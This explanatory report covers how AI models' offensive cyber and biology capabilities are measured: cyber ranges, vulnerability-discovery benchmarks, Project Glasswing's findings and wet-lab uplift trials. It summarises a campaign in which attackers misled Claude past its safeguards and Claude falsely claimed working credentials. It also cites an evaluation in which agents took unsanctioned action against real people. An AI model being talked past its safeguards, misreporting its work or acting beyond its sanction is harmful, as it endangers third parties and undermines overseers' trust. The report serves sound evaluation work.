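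The later Claude models have also improved, though less dramatically. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests Anthropic published, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

All of these tests leave out part of an attack. Someone else has usually found the flaw already, and the model attacks a single program on a machine set up for the test. ExploitBench, for instance, uses V8 without the rest of the browser.

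### Cyber ranges

AISI built its main range, The Last Ones, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model starts with access to the network, a standard set of security-testing tools, and an instruction to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, break into machines, collect login details, and use them to reach parts of the network that were closed to it. It also has to figure out how an unfamiliar program works. It must do all this without help and remember what it learns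 over a very long session.

Long attacks are hard even for a model that is good at every step. If it had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Models in the range can retry, so these figures are illustrative, but they show why small gains in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. AISI reports the average number of steps completed as well as completed attacks, so readers can see progress before any model finishes.

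Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The attack has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. It later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) and published the results of testing it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

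| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, average of 16 steps out of 32 | No completions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | No completions |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts in the first report, 3 of 10 in the later one | No completions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

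Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can both complete The Last Ones, but ten attempts are too few to determine how much better one is than the other. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and six out of ten with a rate from 31% to 83% (95% confidence intervals). The newer checkpoint's success at Cooling Tower shows that a model's measured ability can change without the release of a new model.

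Failure on a range can be hard to interpret. In Cooling Tower, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

For the models of summer and autumn 2026, the best published evidence on long attacks comes from CyScenarioBench, a set of ten scenarios built by the security company Irregular. A model must plan an attack, carry it out from beginning to end, and recover from setbacks. Epoch AI reported in June that Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular later tested OpenAI's newer models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Google's Gemini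 3 Pro, an earlier model, had completed none.

### An open alternative

AISI and Irregular do not publish most of their tests. This keeps the solutions out of training data, but other researchers must take the results on trust. In June 2026, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an alternative that anyone can download and run.

AgentCyberRange tests two stages of an attack separately. It tests the break-in on 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, some planted and some real, including zero-days. It tests the spread through an internal network on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Some of these machines have no vulnerabilities, so a model has to work out which ones are worth attacking. Some networks also have antivirus-style defences or honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches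 them.

The researchers can give a model three levels of help. In the web tasks, the first level gives only the application's address, the second adds the pages that contain flaws, and the third adds the type of each flaw. In the network tasks, the extra help starts with a map, then adds specific known vulnerabilities and hints. Comparing results across levels shows where a model has trouble. For example, a model that succeeds only when it knows which page to attack has trouble finding the vulnerable pages.

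Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best, completing 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks with the least help. With more specific hints, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the flaws was therefore a large part of the difficulty in the web tasks, but not all of it, since GPT-5.5 still failed two-thirds of them with the more specific hints.

These percentages look low for a model that had completed The Last Ones, which shows how much results depend on test design. Success in one AISI range does not mean a model will succeed in most networks. The systems in the Fudan tests often missed hidden parts of an application and gave inconsistent results when run again. They also had some successes the researchers had not planned for, including finding a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

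### Defenders, noise and planned paths

The main objection to AISI's ranges is that nobody defends them. A real company may have security staff, software that detects intruders, and procedures for cutting off a compromised machine. In AISI's ranges, a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, such as a noisy search of the whole network. For this reason, AISI says it cannot be sure Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

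Testing without defenders also makes unreliable models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. A model that completes an undefended range in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. In a defended network, the first failed attempt may alert the security team, which could prevent a second.

Similar results on networks that AISI did not build have the same limitation. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over two networks while nobody was defending them. The networks were designed for training human security teams, and each simulated an organisation that intruders had already broken into. One also had default passwords and passwords shared between services.

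The available evidence suggests that AI models are still weak at stealth. In Irregular's tests, which measure evasion separately from other skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. Astra was much better at long attacks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly any better at evasion, on which Sol had scored 51%. In the Fudan tests, AI systems also set off honeypots and left warning signs, although some changed their attacks to get past defences on individual machines.

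Developers may have put less effort into stealth than into programming, which ordinary customers pay for. AISI thinks offensive cyber ability may be emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, there is less reason to expect stealth to emerge this way, because it has few uses in ordinary software work. But a developer or attacker could still train a model to be stealthy.

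The designer of a range also arranges its vulnerabilities into a chain that leads to the goal, so a way through is guaranteed. An attacker facing a real company has no such guarantee and may spend days on dead ends. But a large company has many more machines than a range, as well as unplanned flaws, so it may offer more ways in.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests AI models on current commercial and open-source products. The evaluators set a goal but do not plant a flaw or know of a solution in advance. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. It solved none of the seven in the top difficulty category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

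OpenAI got a different result from its tests on hardened software. Its staff gave Astra web access and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and let up to 64 copies of the model work in parallel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the staff found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

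OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, the first of its models to do so. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, but this does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because the targets and the resources available to the model probably differed. OpenAI's tests are strong evidence that Astra can defeat protections built into software, but weaker evidence that it can successfully attack a defended network, since a browser's protections do not detect an intruder and alert defenders.

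AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Until then, the ranges are most useful for judging the threat to small organisations with weak security, many of which, like the ranges, have nobody watching their networks.

### AI-run attacks in the world

Real attacks provide evidence that doesn't depend on artificial targets, but outsiders usually know little about how they happened. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

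Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It searched for weak points, wrote exploits, collected login details and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers got past its safeguards by misleading it about the purpose of the work. Claude also made mistakes that a cyber range might not reveal. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

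The campaign shows that AI can carry out much of a successful attack on real organisations, including some that presumably had defenders. It also took place about seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a far more capable model. But the attacks on most of the targets seem to have failed, and the attackers were a state-sponsored group with experienced staff, not novices. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence that AI can replace skilled attackers than that it can help them do more.

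Some security researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous or as new as Anthropic suggested. They complained that the company had not published technical details, such as the addresses and files the attackers used, that would have let others check its account. The estimate of 80–90% is also hard to interpret, because software may do nearly all the work in an attack and still fail without people to make a few crucial decisions.

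Incidents during evaluations have also provided some unintended evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its cyber tests, and AISI later reported that agents in a routine test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

Sceptics have made a similar case against the alarm over Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports two of their arguments: GPT-5.5 had matched the model on many cyber tests, and the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI responds to the first argument that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was clearly ahead.

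The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do. This is because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against malicious cyber use, only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and victims of an attack do not always know or say that AI was involved. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain.

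## How is the discovery of flaws in real software assessed?

ExploitBench and similar tests start from a known flaw. Attackers and defenders often have to find the flaw first, and this ability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Evaluators either ask a model to rediscover old flaws or let it search current software and then check what it reports.

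### Reproducing, finding and exploiting a flaw

Suppose a flaw makes a photo viewer crash when it opens a certain kind of damaged file. If the flaw is public, a model can reproduce it by reading the description and making a file that causes the crash. If nobody has reported the flaw, the model has to find it using only the program. To exploit the flaw, the model has to make a file that gets the viewer to run an attacker's code.

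In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders, and published figures for all three abilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The only figure for discovery is 81, the number of previously unknown vulnerabilities the model found in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity.

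*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of Firefox flaws but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs and records the ones that cause crashes. For each flaw, the model gets the source code from before the fix and a short description, which usually gives the flaw's approximate location and cause. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program and revise its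 attempts. Human experts need about five hours for this kind of task.

The grader runs the model's input on two versions of the program, one from before the fix and one from just after it. The model gets credit only if the input crashes the earlier version but not the later one. If both crash, the model has probably found a different flaw.

GPT-5 had the best result in the original study, 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. A summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. According to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, scores above 80% had become common on public leaderboards for CyberGym and similar tests by November 2026.

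CyberGym probably can't distinguish between the best models any more. Epoch AI found that about 5% of its flaw descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the instructions don't make clear that finding other flaws earns no credit. When any crash counts as a success, the leading models succeed more than 95% of the time.

A high score is also weaker evidence of skill at discovery than it seems, because the description of the flaw helps the model so much. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because these errors cause crashes that a computer can detect. It therefore leaves out serious flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 flaws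 from 139 projects, tests whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it and write a fix.

### Searching without an answer key

Two rates describe how well a search for unknown flaws has gone:

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

recall = real flaws found / all real flaws in the software

Evaluators can estimate precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, by checking the reports. They cannot calculate recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. If a model reports nothing, the code may be sound or the model may have missed flaws. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects and confirmed 7 new flaws from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found only four of the same flaws, which suggests that many more remained.

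Evaluators have no answer key for flaws in real software, so they have to confirm each finding separately. They usually start with a reproducible crash. The model supplies an input, and a checking tool stops the program if the input makes it misuse memory. Such a crash is strong evidence that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it.

Evaluators then remove duplicates, since many inputs can trigger the same flaw. In the CyberGym experiments, models produced 759 inputs that crashed programs even after the flaw the models were asked to reproduce had been fixed. Only 35 of these inputs still crashed the latest versions, and together they triggered nine new flaws.

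Severity is more a matter of judgment. In April 2026, professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave exactly the same severity grade as the model in 89% of cases. The people who maintain the software have agreed less often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared grades for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, and may know that a dangerous-looking function never receives data from outsiders. But they also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work.

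The last check is whether the maintainer accepts the report and fixes the flaw. Even this check can miss real flaws, because a maintainer may decline to fix one that seems unimportant or may not have read the report yet.

### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google announced in November 2024 that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and might have been about to use. A month later, Google announced the agent's first batch of 20 reported vulnerabilities. Big Sleep found and reproduced each one by itself, but a human expert reviewed the reports before they went out.

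DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated discovery on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they could count the ones the systems missed. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. These systems combined language models with older tools such as random-input testing, so their results do not measure what a model can do alone.

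### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. It gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before other people had similar models.

Carlini and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on Anthropic's existing tests. Searching for zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities, solved this problem and removed the worry that the model had memorised the answers. The researchers gave each copy of the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. Different copies started on different files to reduce duplicate reports, and another copy then filtered out trivial ones.

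The searches found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings, an average of a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the total is a fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, cost roughly $10,000. These figures don't seem to include the cost of paying people to check the results.

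Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in six weeks. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in the version two releases earlier. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures, because companies often fix their own software without explaining how they found each flaw.

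The evidence is better for open-source software, where Anthropic keeps a public count. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

The table combines the May figures, two of which Openwall (2026) quoted from Anthropic's dashboard, with the November ones from Anthropic (2026).

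| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Candidates are suspected flaws that have not yet been checked, so some of the 37,966 may not be real. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious-looking findings first. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

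These counts don't show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws than earlier models, because Glasswing also brought much new spending. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. It cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw in a passage of code is easier than finding that passage in a large program.

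The way models work together also affects the count. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266. The separate agents used 6.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and the agents that shared information used 27 million. A fair comparison between models would have to give them the same token limit and the same set-up.

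### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has been the most persistent critic of Glasswing. In the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) described an analysis by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. Garrity used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The rest were 193 findings not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with unimpressive findings.

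Anthropic did not respond to the magazine before publication, but information on its own pages rebuts part of the criticism. The figure of 217 undercounts the fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 fixed flaws on the same date. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also says that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September. That matches the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period.

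VulnCheck also treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a ledger entry marked "duplicate" repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, which suggests poor sorting more than earlier discovery by others. Other people did find some flaws first, since Garrity had found 18 in September that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

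The broader complaint is better supported. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the 5,087 reports were recent, but Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of them without a check by an outside firm, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic said in October that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

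Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's breakdown, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine still awaited a decision. The share confirmed is far below the 94.2% precision on the dashboard, but curl is an unusually hard target that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, curl now requires low- and medium-severity reports to be made in public.

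### More flaws on record, and what attackers use

Glasswing is a small part of a much larger rise in recorded software vulnerabilities. More than 100,000 were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

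The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of danger, because most of them were in the software before anyone reported them, and reporting a flaw is usually the first step towards fixing it. A steady 1.4% share of exploited flaws is only partly reassuring, because when the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles, in this case to about 1,400. The share may also rise for this year's flaws, since attackers have had less time to use the recent ones and victims may not yet have noticed the attacks.

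VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It argues that this undermines the warnings about Mythos Preview. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six, so the difference is small in absolute terms. A successful programme would also produce a low number, since Anthropic reports flaws privately and maintainers can fix them before attackers hear of them. The figure is evidence against a wave of attacks caused by publishing these flaws, but it is little evidence of what attackers could do if they used the same model and kept the flaws they found secret.

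### Who gains first

A developer can fix a newly found flaw, but an attacker can use it until the fix reaches people's computers. A discovery test therefore measures help for both defence and attack, and its score cannot show which will be greater.

Once flaws are found, an attacker needs only one of them and a working exploit for it, while a defender has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is partly why exploit development worried Anthropic more than discovery. But defenders also benefit from a model that can write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and deserves attention.

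Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code can fix it faster than open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers who have to fit the repairs around other work. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software.

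AI can also write fixes, but less reliably than it finds flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the ways to reach a flaw and sometimes changing how the program behaved. Six difficult cases cannot establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that skilled people still need to check the fixes.

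Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as random-input testing did despite early fears that it would mainly help attackers. In the short run, they think attackers could benefit more if developers release models carelessly. Early access gives defenders a head start, and Anthropic has widened that access since April. In August, the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

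The head start is probably short, because Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models follow closely behind. VulnCheck calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace up to then. Anthropic has since sped up its reporting, but its models find candidates faster than it reports them, so the number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,000 in May to about 33,000 in November. Many of these will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but attackers with a capable open-weight model could find some of the real flaws before the maintainers hear about them.

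## How are biological and chemical capabilities tested?

Evaluators test biological and chemical capabilities indirectly, because no responsible evaluator would make a weapon to find out whether a model's advice was good. A chatbot also can't do laboratory work by itself, so someone has to get the materials, handle the equipment and notice when an experiment is failing. Evaluators therefore test parts of the problem, such as what a model knows, whether it can explain why an experiment failed, whether it can write a workable plan, and whether people do better with its help. All of these tests are less direct than a cyber evaluation, in which a model can attack a test machine and a computer can check whether the attack worked.

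### Expert question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories and exclude overtly hazardous material. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that a large part of laboratory work is interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to do next, which exam-style questions don't test. Scientists often learn these skills from colleagues instead of textbooks.

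*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time (1/2⁴) and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time (1/2¹⁰). Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or a language model.

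According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on a revised version that is harder to pass with shortcuts.

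Comparing models with experts was informative in 2025, when models had only recently overtaken them. It is less useful now that the best models score nearly three times as high as experts. Nobody has shown how much more a model that scores 61% would help someone in a laboratory than one that scores 52%.

Refusals also complicate the scores. SecureBio usually excludes the questions a model refuses from its score. On a related test about especially dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Its score on the rest was higher than that of GPT-5.5, which answered nearly every question, but the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI avoided this problem by giving SecureBio a version without safeguards.

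### AISI's comparisons with PhD-level experts

AISI wrote two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' score, and chemistry scores were catching up. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from laboratory photographs, which matters for novices who can't describe what they see in technical language.

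AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An automated grader scores each protocol out of ten for feasibility, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Such a grader might reward a protocol that reads well but would fail, so AISI had some protocols tried in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. A year later, they had become good at finding pieces of information but still struggled with a biological design task that required them to combine several pieces in the right order.

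Newer tests are designed to resemble everyday research more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the images in published papers are often cleaner than what a scientist sees at the bench. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test, in which the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that academics have not yet made public, so it can't have memorised them. But a model that interprets data well may still be poor at teaching someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

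### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures the help directly, with a design similar to that of a drug trial:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and assign them to two groups at random. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the model, and the researchers could mistake their enthusiasm for the model's effect.
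2. Both groups can use the ordinary internet, but only one can use the model. The group without it, the control group, provides the baseline for judging marginal risk.
3. Everyone attempts the same harmless proxy task.
4. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model, so their expectations can't affect the scores.
5. The researchers compare the groups, often with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share who succeed with the model / share who succeed without it

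A ratio of 2 means that people with the model succeeded twice as often as people without it. Researchers also report a 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, researchers cannot rule out that the model made no difference.

Some trials report odds instead, which can make an effect look larger. AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with the model, which is 2.7 times as high.

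### Trials on paper and at a computer

In May 2025, Anthropic published an early trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model gave notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put it under a stricter safety standard. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for being too small. Some had only 8 to 10 participants, so one unusually able person could change the result.

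Zhang and colleagues ran a longer study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some novices could use several leading models of 2025 and check one against another. They were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts without AI on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

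The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, so safeguards were not the main problem.

This study was also small. Ten people did the written tasks, switching between working with and without a model, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. The results are good evidence that models help people answer hard biology questions, but nobody had to carry out an experiment.

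### The Active Site laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial, with 153 novices, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

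Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favourable one afterwards.

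That measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

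The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined all five tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

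### Why did high test scores not lead to success in the laboratory?

Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, which had already beaten most virologists on SecureBio's test. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. But an effect as large as the fourfold gain in Zhang and colleagues' study seems unlikely for a typical laboratory task, so the difference still needs explaining.

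Question sets may be a poor measure of how much a model helps novices. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Consistent with this, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. By contrast, AISI reported that novices in its own laboratory studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows that extra use causes success or failure, because both determined people and people who are stuck may ask more questions.

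A lack of hands-on skill is another possible barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. But growing cells depends heavily on hands-on skill, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. The models were less useful on a task that included a lot of computer work, where they often gave wrong answers.

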